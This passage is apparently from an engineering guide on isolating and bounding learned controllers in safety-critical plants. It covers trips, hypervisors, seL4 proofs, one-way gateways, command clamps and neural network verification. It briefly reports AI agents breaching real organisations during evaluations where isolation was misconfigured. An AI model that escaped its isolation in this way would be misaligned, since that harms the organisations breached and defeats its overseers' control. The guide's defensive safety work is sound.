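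| Defence line | Purpose | Relation to the control system |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Runs the reactor and trips it early, before line 3 has to act | Contains the control system |
| 3 | Shuts down, isolates and cools the reactor | Has its own logic, rooms and power, and sends data one way |
| 4a | Backs up line 3 if it fails completely | Shares some sensors and power supplies with line 2 |

The other lines cover the quality of the design, severe accidents and emergency planning.

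Line 3 has three divisions, each with its own sensors, power supply and fire-protected rooms. It acts when two of the three signal a trip, and a division that stops communicating counts as signalling one. The line 2 equipment is in a different building and sends nothing to line 3 during operation. Operators can also cut power to the solenoids with switches that use no software.

Line 2's early trips need power to act, the opposite of de-energise-to-trip, so a dead power supply in line 2 does not cause a needless shutdown or put a demand on line 3. This is reasonable only because line 3 still provides protection if the early trips fail.

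Commands to the motors that move the control rods follow a priority rule like the tank's. Normally, a rod controller in line 2 positions the 57 rods. If any line signals a shutdown, separate panels send the motors a command to drive the rods in, which overrides the rod controller. This command lasts at least four minutes, long enough to insert the rods fully. A single relay failure in these panels can affect only one rod.

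The design permits weaker independence between lines 2 and 4a. They need separate cabinets, separate cable routes and electrical isolation from each other, but few other separations. Some sensors feed both lines through splitters, analogue devices that copy a signal so that a fault on one output cannot disturb the others. The applicant argues that the safety analysis never relies on a shared sensor in both lines for the same event. Line 2 also has a fourth signal of its own for important measurements, in case the splitters fail together.

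NRC staff warned that line 4a may be less reliable than claimed if the two lines are too closely connected, and they expect to examine this before granting an operating licence. They found the preliminary design sufficient for a construction permit, although the application did not yet include the required analysis of common-cause failures in the digital systems.

Lines 2 and 3 overlap less. Both use data from the same neutron detectors inside the reactor, which the applicant attributes to practical limitations. Isolating devices stop faults in line 2 from travelling back. An engineer putting a learned controller in line 2 would therefore have a fairly strong argument that line 3 is independent of it, but would need a separate argument for line 4a.

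### One platform or two

Some manufacturers sell integrated platforms that run the controller and the trips on one family of equipment, sometimes on the same processor. Their main attraction is cost, because the plant needs only one set of spare parts, one programming tool and one training course. They also have fewer parts to fail, and no link between two manufacturers' systems that could be misconfigured.

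Advocates can also point to better diagnostics. If the trip's transmitter sticks at 3.5 m, the fault in an isolated trip will go unnoticed until the next test, which may be a year away. A platform that receives both level readings can raise an alarm as soon as they disagree.

The main objection to running the controller and the trip on the same equipment is common-cause failure. A faulty software update could both make the controller overfill the tank and stop the trip from acting. Sharing equipment also makes the safety system more complex. In its 2007 guidance, the NRC advises against running anything in a safety system that its safety function does not need, such as a comparison of sensor readings, even if the addition would improve reliability. Extra software means more opportunities for error.

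The diagnostic benefit is available without integration. In the BWRX-300, line 3 sends its readings through one-way links to a monitor in the control equipment. The monitor compares them continuously and raises an alarm when they differ, and it can fail without affecting the trips. The tank could use the same arrangement, with a small computer that received both readings and could only sound an alarm.

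The remaining reason to share a platform is cost, which can be a good reason where a failure would do little harm. An owner might reasonably accept a shared platform for a tank of water, but not for a tank of petrol.

A learned controller strengthens the case for separation. Under the IEEE 603 rule on shared equipment, a processor that ran both the learned controller and the trip logic would be safety equipment. Its owner would have to justify everything on it to the standard for safety equipment, and again after each retraining. A common compromise is to buy both systems from one manufacturer but give each its own processor, sensors and power supply. This keeps much of the saving in staff training and spare parts, but the two systems may still share a flaw in the manufacturer's software.

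### Proving that the trip wins

An ordinary trip test can pass even when the priority wiring is faulty. If the controller is commanding "close" when the technician raises the trip's reading, the valve will close whether or not the trip works. This is more likely with a learned controller that receives the trip's reading over the one-way link, because it may respond to the simulated high level by closing the valve itself.

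The technician therefore has to force the controller's output to "open" and hold it there throughout the test. For the tank, with the true level low and a colleague standing by a hand valve in the feed line, the test could run as follows:

1. Force the controller's output to fully open, and confirm that the valve is fully open.
2. Raise the trip's reading past 4.5 m, and confirm that the valve closes completely within 20 s.
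3. Press reset while the reading is still high, and confirm that nothing happens.
4. Lower the reading, switch the controller's output repeatedly between "open" and "close", and confirm that the valve stays shut.
5. Set the controller's output to "close", press reset, and confirm that the valve opens only when the controller next commands it.
6. Cut the solenoid's power while the valve is open, and confirm that the valve closes.

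In the second step, lifting the trip's float or filling its measuring chamber is better than feeding 18.4 mA into the logic, because an injected current does not test the transmitter. The valve should start fully open, since it then has furthest to travel. If there are two valves in series, the technician should check the position of each, because the flow will stop even if only one has closed. A second person should then confirm that the forced output has been removed and that the trip is back in service, because a test can leave the switch disabled, as was possible at Buncefield.

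Some plants cannot perform the whole test while running. The BWRX-300's two-solenoid arrangement lets technicians test each division as far as its solenoid without shutting down the reactor, but these tests do not show that the rods will move. Regular testing is still part of the protection. After reviewing how failures of reactor control systems, alone or in combination, could cause overfilling and other hazards, NRC staff recommended that plants install overfill protection and periodically verify that it works.

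Replacing the solenoid, the valve or the wiring means repeating the priority test, but retraining the controller does not, as long as its connections stay the same. The test overrides the controller's output, so the result does not depend on the controller's program.

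## Shared computers, networks and engineering access

Some owners cannot give the protection software its own computer. A second computer adds weight to a drone or small vehicle and draws power. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, give these as reasons for running a neural network and the software that guards against it on one chip. Even where the computers are separate, a network often connects them, and engineers need some way to change the protection system's program and settings. A learned controller, or an intruder on its computer, might reach the protection system through a shared computer, the network or the engineers' access.

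### Two programs on one processor

Engineers have to show what ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls "freedom from interference", which means that a fault in one component cannot spread to another and make it violate a safety requirement. For software, the standard considers interference through memory, processor time and messages. If the tank's trip and its learned controller run on the same processor, the controller could interfere with the trip in any of these ways.

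On a shared computer, the trip setpoint is a number in memory. If a programming error makes the controller write past the end of a list, it could replace 4.5 with 45, and the trip would never act. Memory protection prevents this. The processor holds a table of the memory that each program may read or write, and checks every access against it. If the controller tries to write to the trip's memory, the hardware blocks the attempt and the operating system can stop the controller. Only the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, can change the table, so a flaw in the kernel could defeat this protection.

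The trip program also needs regular processor time. Suppose it takes 1 ms and should run every 100 ms. A controller stuck in an endless loop could keep it from running at all. With time partitioning, a fixed schedule reserves, say, the first 5 ms of every 100 ms for the trip, and a hardware timer takes the processor away from the controller at the end of its turn, even if the controller hasn't finished. The tank can tolerate short delays, because at the design-basis rise of 0.01 m/s, one missed turn uses 1 mm of the 0.2 m margin.

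The greater danger is that the trip program stops altogether. The program therefore has to reset a watchdog, which is a separate timer circuit, at least once a second. If it doesn't, the watchdog cuts the solenoid's current and the valve closes. The watchdog cannot detect a trip program that resets it on time but uses the wrong setpoint.

Messages can arrive late, twice, corrupted, from a false sender or not at all. The tank's trip needs no messages from the controller, so the simplest defence is to give the controller no way to send any. A runtime guard has to read the controller's commands, so it needs other defences. It can detect lost and repeated messages from their numbers, delays from time stamps and corruption from checksums, but none of these checks detects a bad command that arrives intact. A buffer that holds only the latest command helps against flooding, because the guard can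 read it at its own pace however many commands the controller sends.

In ISO 26262, freedom from interference is weaker than independence, which also requires the absence of common-cause failures. Two perfectly partitioned programs on the same chip will both stop if its power supply or clock fails, so the watchdog needs to be outside the chip.

### Hypervisors and shared hardware

Neural networks usually run on large software libraries under a general-purpose operating system such as Linux, but a trip program needs very little of this. A hypervisor is software that divides one computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, so the controller can run on Linux and the trip program on something much smaller. A type 1 hypervisor runs directly on the hardware, with no other operating system beneath it, which leaves less code to check. It can permanently assign processor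 cores, memory and devices to each virtual machine, so the trip program keeps running if the controller crashes its copy of Linux.

The cores still share other hardware, including caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. If the controller's data pushes the trip's data out of a shared cache, the trip runs more slowly, even though the controller has never touched the trip's memory. Sison (2026) explains in *Where are we with Time Protection* that the same effect leaks information, because a program that finds its own data slow to fetch can work out which memory another program has used. As a remedy, he describes dividing the larger cache between the programs, clearing the smaller ones at each switch between programs, and padding each switch to a fixed duration.

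In *seL4 State of the Union*, Heiser (2020) distinguishes between observing another program's speed, which breaches confidentiality, and changing it, which can cause a missed deadline and so breach integrity. A trip function handles little confidential information, so missed deadlines matter more than leaks.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data to and from main memory, is another shared resource. A network with 100 MB of parameters that runs 50 times a second may need to read 5 GB every second, and the core running the trip has to wait for memory while those reads are served. Some hypervisors count each core's memory accesses and pause any core that has used up its allowance.

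Some devices, such as network cards, write to main memory without going through a processor core. The processor's memory table does not restrict this direct memory access, but a second table, in a unit called an IOMMU, can if engineers set it up correctly. Without an IOMMU, a faulty driver could make a device overwrite the setpoint.

Accelerators, processors specialised for neural-network arithmetic, commonly use direct memory access too, and they make timing harder to predict. Nesti and colleagues point out that graphics processors reduce average response time but add highly variable delays, especially when several networks share a processor. A trip program should therefore never have to wait for an accelerator.

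### Measurements on one shared chip

Nesti and colleagues used AMD's Zynq UltraScale+ chip to build a Simplex system, in which a simple controller can take over from a learned one. A type 1 hypervisor called CLARE partitioned the cache, reserved memory bandwidth and controlled communication between two virtual machines.

The first test system balanced a pendulum. The neural network ran under Linux with three virtual processors and 2 GB of memory. The safety software had one virtual processor, 256 MB of memory and a small real-time operating system. Linux had no direct access to the sensors or the motor. It received the pendulum's state from the safety software and returned a command through a port that held only the latest value. Every 2 ms, the safety software checked whether Linux was still supplying fresh values.

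The second system was a small rover with a virtual machine for each side and a one-way buffer in each direction. The researchers sent a 64-byte message from one side to the other and back 10,000 times, and more than 99% of the round trips took 10 microseconds or less.

On the pendulum, the complete exchange, including the neural network's calculation, took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms in 10,000 samples. The control period was 4 ms, so the slowest exchange left only about 0.02 ms, and a longer test might have included a slower one. If a command had arrived late, the safety software could still have switched to the simple controller. Delays this short would hardly matter to the tank's trip.

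The experiments barely tested the isolation. The pendulum's network had only 769 trained parameters, and neither system used an accelerator, so the learned side probably used shared memory lightly. The simulated attack on the rover doubled the network's output but did not include an attempt to break out of the virtual machine. The rover's safety side also ran a reduced version of Linux with robotics software that sometimes behaved unexpectedly, a far more complicated setup than the logic of a conventional trip.

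### A formal definition of non-interference

Measurements cover only the loads tested, whereas a proof could cover everything the controller might do. Such a proof first needs an exact definition of non-interference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) gave one in *Security Policies and Security Models* for computer security, where the usual aim is that users without clearance see the same outputs whatever the cleared users do. SRI, whose computer scientists developed the theory, describes non-interference as a relation between two domains in which nothing done in the first can affect what can later be observed from the second.

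For the tank, let w be any sequence of controller actions and instrument readings. Let purge(w) be the same sequence with the controller's actions deleted, and let out(w) be the trip's output at the end of w. The controller does not interfere with the trip if

out(w) = out(purge(w)) for every sequence w.

Suppose that the controller can change the setpoint, and compare these two sequences:

- w: the controller changes the setpoint to 4.7 m, and the trip's instrument then reads 4.6 m. The output is "stay open".
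- purge(w): the trip's instrument reads 4.6 m. The output is "close".

The outputs differ, so the controller interferes with the trip. If the controller could send commands only to its own valve, the output would be "close" with or without them. The condition restricts only the controller's effect on the trip, so the trip may still send its readings to the controller.

The condition applies only to the computer. It keeps the reading at 4.6 m when the controller's actions are deleted, even though the level may have reached 4.6 m only because the controller opened the feed. A computer could meet the condition while the controller opened both feeds and the tank overflowed. The simple version above also leaves out time, so a trip that sent the right command a minute late would still pass. No runtime guard can meet the condition, because a guard's output has to depend on the controller's commands.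 Later versions of the theory allow influence through specified channels.

### What the seL4 proofs establish

The best-known proofs of this kind are for seL4, a microkernel (a kernel reduced to basic functions such as memory protection and message passing). The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification states, and that for some processors the proof extends to the machine code. Other proofs establish that one program cannot change another's data, obstruct its access to resources or learn its information without authorisation. The last property is a form of Goguen and Meseguer's condition. If the trip is the observer, the controller can affect what the trip observes only through channels that the engineer has authorised.

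The engineer still has to authorise the right accesses. If the configuration gives the controller write access to the trip's memory, even a correct kernel will allow the write. Developers have also proved the kernel correct only in certain configurations. According to *seL4 News*, the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors are now complete. Barry (2026) explains that these proofs cover the virtual processors that run guest operating systems, so the learned controller could run on its own copy of Linux on top of a verified kernel.

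According to *What the Proofs Assume*, also from the seL4 Foundation, the proofs hold only if the hardware, about 340 lines of low-level Arm code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code and the cache management all work correctly. Devices with direct memory access must also be absent or well behaved. If a learned controller needs an accelerator, someone would therefore have to verify the accelerator's driver as well. An IOMMU could confine the device, but the foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists no configuration that covers an IOMMU.

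The proofs also do not establish that the kernel responds in time. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes ongoing work to rebuild an analysis of the longest time the kernel can take. The earlier analysis became unusable around 2017, when nobody maintained its software tool and no sound data on hardware delays was available. The first result of the new work, about 21 million processor cycles, is meant only as an order of magnitude because it uses placeholder values for those delays. At 1 GHz, this would be about 21 ms. The tank's level would rise only 0.2 mm in that time, but the controller of Nesti's pendulum would miss about five periods.

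A newer version of seL4 gives each program an enforced budget of processor time. Its proof of correctness is complete for RISC-V processors but not yet for 64-bit Arm, and verification of seL4 on several cores is still in progress. So no verified configuration yet combines virtual machines, time budgets and several cores.

The seL4 Foundation reports no functional defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the proof was finished in 2009, but defects have been found elsewhere. The foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes two that affected verified Arm configurations because they were in parts that the proofs assume are correct. One allowed a program with enough permissions to crash the system, and the other could corrupt a value belonging to another program. A third defect, in an unverified configuration for Intel-type processors, allowed a malicious virtual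 machine and the program managing it to run their own code inside the kernel. The next release fixed further defects outside the proofs, some of which the AI developer Anthropic had reported.

This record supports using a verified kernel, since an engineer can see from the published assumptions where defects are still likely. It also supports keeping the watchdog outside the chip, because the tank's valve would stay open if the kernel crashed and left the solenoid energised.

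### One-way gateways and push-only data

Separate computers share no memory or processor time, but a network between them can still carry harmful commands or too much traffic. If the trip's level reading travelled over the controller's network, a burst of other data could delay it. Dedicated wiring from the instrument to the trip logic, and from there to the solenoid, prevents that delay. The trip then needs the network only to send out readings.

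A one-way gateway applies the one-way fibre principle to a whole network. Ordinary network protocols require the receiver to acknowledge data, which is impossible over a one-way link. The gateway therefore uses two computers, one at each end of the link. The first acknowledges the data and sends it across, and the second passes it on. The sender cannot detect whether the data arrived, so messages must be numbered to let the receiver detect gaps. One-way communication is harder inside a single computer because of timing effects. A talk at the seL4 Summit (2026) covered designs meant to prevent even a timing signal from travelling backwards, but these designs have not yet been verified.

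A tank could have one gateway between the trip and the control network and another between the plant and the internet. The second would rule out running a learned controller in a remote data centre, because its commands could not reach the plant. The owner would have to run the controller on site, send operating data out for training, and bring in each new version through a separate, supervised transfer.

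In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from seven countries recommend much the same pattern for AI in industrial plants generally. They prefer that the plant push data out, or that an intermediary pass it on, without giving the AI system persistent access to the plant's network. Persistent access could make the AI system a permanent route for attackers. For data going to business networks, the agencies recommend one-way transfer and intermediate storage that staff can audit. They also advise owners to ask suppliers whether a product can work on site without a continuous internet connection, and to keep control over switching its AI features off.

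The agencies want every process that uses AI to have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should set performance and safety thresholds for switching, and their emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system. For the tank, a PID controller could take over when commands from the learned controller stopped arriving. Staff who suspected an intrusion could then unplug the learned controller without stopping production, so they would have less reason to hesitate. The guidance is voluntary. The failsafe does not replace the trip, because the PID controller could also overfill the tank.

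One mistake can remove isolation that depends on software settings. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that AI agents at Anthropic had breached three real organisations during evaluations with misconfigured isolation. A one-way fibre avoids this risk because it has no settings to misconfigure.

### Who can change the trip

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia tried to reprogram its safety controllers, using malicious software that researchers later named TRITON. They had gained access to an engineering workstation, which engineers use to write and load the trip logic. The key switch that should have blocked reprogramming was set to allow it. The safety controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion.

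The attack did not involve a learned controller, but it showed that giving the trip its own sensor, logic and valve does not protect it from someone who can rewrite the logic. Learned controllers may also increase the use of engineering access, because their owners might install a retrained version every month, while a plant may leave a PID controller's program alone for years. If engineers load these versions from the workstation that also programs the trip, a mistake or intrusion during any update could reach both systems. Each system should have its own workstation, and the learned controller's computer should hold no software or passwords for programming the trip.

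A key switch on the trip logic typically has one position for normal running and another for programming. In some designs, the trip's software reads the key's position and accepts or rejects changes accordingly, so a flaw in that software could defeat the switch. Under the NRC's 2007 guidance on digital equipment, the switch should interrupt the connection physically or through circuitry that contains no software. Unplugging the programming cable also breaks the connection. The key can still be left in the programming position, as at the Saudi plant, so an alarm should sound as long as programming is possible.

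Setpoints need the same protection, because some systems allow staff to change them from a screen without editing the program. Changing the tank's 4.5 m setpoint should require the key, a second person's approval and a new test with a real or simulated level. The trip can send its current setpoint through the one-way link to a small computer that raises an alarm if the value is no longer 4.5 m. An intruder who had rewritten the trip's program could make it send 4.5 m whatever the true setpoint, so the periodic test is still necessary.

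A physical switch wired to the trip is a better bypass than a button on the controller's screen. If a plant has several trips and only one bypass key, staff can disable only one trip at a time. The switch should raise an alarm and have a time limit. On the tank, a second contact on the same switch can keep both feeds shut during a bypass by cutting the current to their solenoids. The learned controller may still recommend a bypass or a new setpoint, but a person has to fetch the key to make the change.

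A technician can check these barriers from the learned controller's computer. With the trip's key in the running position, the technician tries to change the setpoint, load a program and switch on a bypass, and confirms at the trip that nothing has changed. These attempts test only known connections and would not reveal a forgotten modem or a supplier's remote-maintenance link, so someone also has to trace every cable that enters the trip's cabinet.

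## Fixed limits on what the controller can command

A learned controller that cannot access the trip can still overfill the tank, because it operates the feed valves. Engineers can restrict which commands reach those valves. If the plant stays safe under every sequence of commands that the restrictions allow, safety does not depend on the controller being correct, so nobody has to examine its training.

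For the tank, the engineer shows that the level stays below 5.0 m for every permitted sequence of commands and every disturbance in the design basis. The valves receive only permitted sequences, so this result holds whatever the learned controller computes. Adelard lists a system's tolerance of incorrect outputs among the factors that affect the risk of using AI. This argument is the extreme case, in which the plant can tolerate any incorrect output. Adelard also recommends that Britain's nuclear industry develop its assurance methods on AI with at most "limited control" before attempting full autonomy.

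### Clamps, rate limits and physical stops

A clamp limits the value of a command. Suppose the tank's second feed can deliver 0.20 m³/s through a valve whose flow is proportional to its opening. A clamp at 50% reduces any larger command to 50%, which limits the flow to 0.10 m³/s. The clamp has to run outside the learned controller's program, on separate hardware or in a protected partition, so that retraining cannot alter it.

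Even a clamp this simple can be written incorrectly. A neural network whose arithmetic overflows may output "not a number", a special value for invalid results. In most programming languages, testing whether this value is larger or smaller than any number returns false. A clamp that replaces commands above 50% and below 0%, and passes everything else, will therefore pass the invalid value to the valve. A safer clamp passes a command only if it lies between 0% and 50%, and otherwise closes the valve.

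Even with the valve's opening clamped, flow still rises with the square root of the pressure difference across the valve. If that difference doubled, the half-open valve would pass 0.14 m³/s and the level would peak at 4.88 m in the worst case. If it quadrupled, the flow would be 0.20 m³/s and the level would just reach the rim. The engineer therefore needs to know the highest supply pressure before choosing the clamp.

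A rate limit restricts how fast a command can change. If the valve can open by only 1 percentage point a second, a sudden command to open it fully takes 100 s to carry out, which gives operators and other equipment time to respond. A rate limit alone would still let the valve open fully, so it supplements the clamp. It should apply only to opening. If it also applied to closing, a fully open valve would take 100 s to shut, and at the design-basis rate the level could rise 1.0 m in that time.

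Two individually acceptable commands can add up to too much flow, as when the learned controller opened both feeds and produced 0.30 m³/s. One remedy is to scale both commands down whenever their sum exceeds 0.10 m³/s, so that requests for 0.10 and 0.20 m³/s become about 0.03 and 0.07 m³/s. But this calculation uses commanded flows rather than actual ones. If the first valve has jammed open at 0.10 m³/s while the controller commands it to close, the calculation will still allow another 0.10 m³/s through the second. An interlock avoids this error by keeping one feed shut until a switch confirms that the other valve has closed.

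Physical stops can limit flow without any calculation. A screw on the actuator can prevent a valve from opening beyond a set point, and a plate with a small hole can restrict a pipe. If both feeds join a single pipe before the tank, one restriction there limits their combined flow however far the valves open. An inspector can measure the hole, and no software can change it, although erosion can enlarge it over the years. The restriction also applies to operators, who might want a higher flow in an emergency.

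The engineer can also let the learned controller choose only the target level for a PID controller, instead of commanding the valves directly. The 2025 survey of reinforcement learning in process engineering favoured this arrangement for well-understood plants. A clamp keeps the target within a fixed range, and the engineer can analyse the PID controller by conventional methods. A limit on how fast the target may change is still necessary, because PID control can overshoot after a sudden change, and a target that moves up and down at the wrong frequency can make the overshoot grow.

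### The worst permitted sequence

To test a set of limits, the engineer replaces the learned controller with the most damaging sequence of commands the limits allow and sets everything else in the design basis to its worst value. For the tank, the outlet is shut and the trip's instrument reads 0.1 m low.

With the combined feed limited to 0.10 m³/s, the worst sequence is to open the feed fully and leave it open. The level equals its starting value plus the accumulated net inflow divided by the tank's area, so extra inflow at any moment can only raise the later level. The peak is 4.8 m, as before, and this calculation covers every sequence that any controller could send, provided that the trip works.

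A random number generator would pass the same test, so passing it is no evidence that a controller controls well. Suppose a generator picked a new feed flow between 0 and 0.10 m³/s every minute, while the outflow stayed at 0.05 m³/s. The level would typically move 0.17 m in the first minute. Because the movements partly cancel, it would typically be 0.64 m from its start after about 14 minutes. Starting from 3.5 m, it would be more likely than not to pass 4.14 m within the first hour. The tank would not overflow as long as the trip worked, but the trip would activate far too often.

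### The tank's operating envelope

To avoid unnecessary trips, the engineer gives the learned controller an operating envelope, the set of states in which it is allowed to keep the plant. A simple runtime guard can enforce the envelope's upper edge by closing the controller's feed valve when the level gets too high. The engineer has to work out how high the guard's reading can get before the guard must close the valve.

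As in the hazard analysis, the trip may act at a true level of 4.4 m, and the guard's own instrument may read 0.1 m low. The guard has to stop the rise before the trip acts. It reads the level once a second, so the level may pass the threshold just after one reading and go unnoticed until the next. The controller's valve then takes 15 s to close. In those 16 s the level can rise 0.16 m, so the guard must act at a reading of

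4.4 m − 0.1 m − (0.10 m³/s ÷ 10 m²) × (1 s + 15 s) = 4.14 m.

The hazard analysis gave 4.1 m because it assumed a valve that took 20 s and left out the sampling time.

After closing the feed, the guard should keep it shut until the level has fallen some way, say to 3.9 m, for the same reason that the trip needs a latch. With an outflow of 0.05 m³/s, the level takes at least 48 s to fall from 4.14 m to 3.9 m.

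The margin reduces the tank's usable volume by 3.6 m³, or 8%, from 45 m³ at the trip setpoint to 41.4 m³ at the guard's threshold. Of this, 1 m³ allows for error in the trip's instrument, 1 m³ for error in the guard's instrument and 1.6 m³ for the delay. A valve that closed in 5 s would recover 1 m³, and two instruments accurate to 0.02 m would recover 1.6 m³. Halving the maximum feed would recover 0.8 m³, but the tank would fill more slowly.

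The usable volume is even smaller if the guard should act only rarely. The guard's instrument may read 0.1 m high, so the guard may act at a true level of 4.04 m. If a PID controller's instrument can read 0.1 m low and the level can overshoot its target by 0.2 m, the highest target that never sets off the guard is 3.74 m, or 37.4 m³. An owner who bought a learned controller to make better use of the tank would notice this loss.

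The calculation cautiously assumes full flow until the valve is completely shut. If the flow fell steadily to zero over the 15 s, the level would rise about 0.08 m less, and the owner could use another 0.75 m³. But many valves pass most of their flow until they are nearly closed, so someone would have to measure this one first.

### Where fixed limits stop working

The tank is unusually easy because more inflow always means a higher level. In many plants, the worst sequence of commands is not obvious. A controller with ten outputs, each of which can be at its minimum or maximum, has 1,024 combinations of extreme commands, and ten successive commands give about 10³⁰ possible sequences. The worst case may not even involve extreme values, so simulating a selection of sequences may miss it.

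Commands that are safe one at a time can be dangerous in a particular order. For example, suppose a chemical reactor receives 1.2 kg of an ingredient every minute, and each kilogram releases 500 kJ when it reacts. In a hot reactor, the ingredient reacts as it arrives and releases 10 kW, which a 15 kW cooler can easily remove. In a cold reactor, it accumulates. If the controller feeds the cold reactor for an hour and then heats it, 72 kg may react within ten minutes and release 60 kW, four times what the cooler can remove. The feed rate and the heating stay within their limits throughout. The reactor also needs a limit on the amount of unreacted ingredient, which depends on past commands. A fixed clamp cannot work out a correction from the plant's current state, as a runtime guard can.

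The tank has a slower version of this problem. A controller that opened and closed the feed valve every 30 s would put it through 2,880 cycles a day and wear it out without breaking any limit on value or flow.

Engineers can always make the argument succeed by tightening the limits, but this may remove the reason for using a learned controller. Suppose the learned controller could adjust a PID controller's feed command by only 1 percentage point, or 0.001 m³/s. In the half hour before a large morning withdrawal, it could add at most 1.8 m³ to the tank, and the PID controller would probably cancel some of that. Adelard notes that an AI system may follow a good plan whose early steps look unconventional or even like a failure. For example, a controller might let the level fall unusually low overnight to make room for a delivery. Tight limits would prevent such plans as well as real failures.

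### Proving bounds on a network's output

Instead of tightening the limits, an engineer can try to prove that this particular neural network never issues the dangerous commands. The engineer chooses a region of inputs, such as all level readings from 3.8 to 4.2 m, and a property the output must have, such as "keep the feed shut above 4.14 m". Software then looks for either a proof that the property holds throughout the region or a counterexample, an input that violates it. A proof covers every input in the region, while testing covers only the inputs tried. The property must be clear enough to check, but the engineer doesn't need a complete specification of the controller.

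A very small network shows how the method works. Its input is the level reading *x*, and it has two neurons of a common type called ReLU, which replace negative numbers with zero:

- *a* = max(0, *x* − 3)
- *b* = max(0, *x* − 3.5)

The output, *a* − *b*, is the valve opening, where 1 means fully open. The engineer wants to prove that the opening stays below 0.75 for all readings from 3.8 to 4.2 m.

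Over that region, *a* lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and *b* between 0.3 and 0.7. The true opening is always 0.5, but these ranges only place it between 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 and 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is not good enough. The estimate is too wide because it combines the largest *a* with the smallest *b*, although no single reading produces both.

One solution is to split the region in two. The same calculation then gives an opening between 0.3 and 0.7 for both halves, 3.8 to 4.0 m and 4.0 to 4.2 m. Both results are below 0.75, which completes the proof. Another solution is to keep the formulas for *a* and *b* instead of only their ranges. Throughout the region, *a* is *x* − 3 and *b* is *x* − 3.5, so *x* cancels and the opening is exactly 0.5. The leading verification tools combine linear formulas of this kind with repeated splitting.

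The difficulty of verifying a network grows quickly with its size. Each ReLU neuron either passes its input or outputs zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of neuron states. Verification tools avoid examining most of these combinations, but no known method is fast in every case.

### How large a network the tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual comparison of neural network verification tools. Thirteen tools competed on up to 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. α,β-CROWN also won the previous year, when only seven tools were ranked (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

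The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters. The networks related to control were much smaller:

| Application | Inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to pilots on avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 |
| Steering an aircraft along a taxiway | 4 | 203,000 |
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 6 | 275 |
| Safety of several standard control tasks | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 |

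When researchers first attempted the 186 ACAS Xu problems, some took days and others never finished, but the competition now allows 116 s for each. A controller for the tank, with a few inputs and a few hundred neurons, is well within the size range these tools are built for.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. Ladner and colleagues include among their test problems networks trained to resist small changes to an image. When the proposer of these problems ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties of one such network, 14% were still undecided after 1,000 s each. For two other networks in the set, the figure was just over 1%. If an owner verifies every retrained version, some may therefore take much longer than others or yield no answer.

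A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produced it. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false report of a proof is harder to detect. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and it includes problems with known answers to expose faulty tools. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and its second place suggests that it is effective. For a safety argument, though, an engineer would want at least two tools that use different methods to agree.

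Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many tools calculate with exact numbers, but the plant's computer rounds at every step, so a result very close to the limit may not hold on the real machine. For the tank, where the opening is limited to 0.75, proving that it stays below 0.74 would leave ample room for rounding.

### Following the network and the plant together

Bounds on a single command are not enough to determine where a long series of commands will take the plant, so the engineer calculates the reachable states, which are all the states the plant could be in at each moment.

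Suppose the tank level starts between 3.4 and 3.6 m. The tool bounds the network's commands over this range, which might give a net inflow between −0.01 and +0.01 m³/s. Over the next 10 s the level can change by up to 0.01 m either way, so the new range is 3.39 to 3.61 m. The tool then repeats the calculation from this range. If the range never reaches 4.14 m, the controller stays within its envelope for the time covered.

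In this example the calculated range grows, although a good controller would make the actual range shrink. The controller reduces the feed when the level is high, but the simple calculation pairs the highest level with the highest inflow. Better tools track how level and inflow are related, but they still overestimate the range somewhat, and the error accumulates with every step.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 problems of this kind. No network had more than about 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, and the largest controller had 12 inputs and six outputs. The results varied widely:

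| Problem | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance from another | 5 s | All four tools proved it safe within 4 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach succeeded only from a far smaller range of starting states |
| Cart balancing a pole | 10 s | CORA proved it in about 4 minutes, but only with starting ranges 40% as wide as specified |
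| Spacecraft approaching another | 40 s | No tool proved it for the full range of starting states |

In the spacecraft problem, simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's calculated range of states grew out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety rule, which ties the permitted speed to the distance. The tools could solve almost the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach had become several times faster on some of them.

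Some training methods make a controller easier to verify, so an owner who wants a proof should consider this when choosing how to train the controller. For a robot that had to avoid an obstacle, the verification tool CORA took 412 s to verify a conventionally trained network and 2.3 s to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

Most of these proofs cover seconds, but a tank runs for years. A proof of forward invariance has no time limit. It shows that every state in the envelope leads to another state in the envelope after one step, so the plant can never leave. The control tasks in the last row of the VNN-COMP table require this property for every state in a bounded region. Their networks have only two to six state variables, which would be enough for the tank but not for a whole chemical plant.

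### What the plant model leaves out

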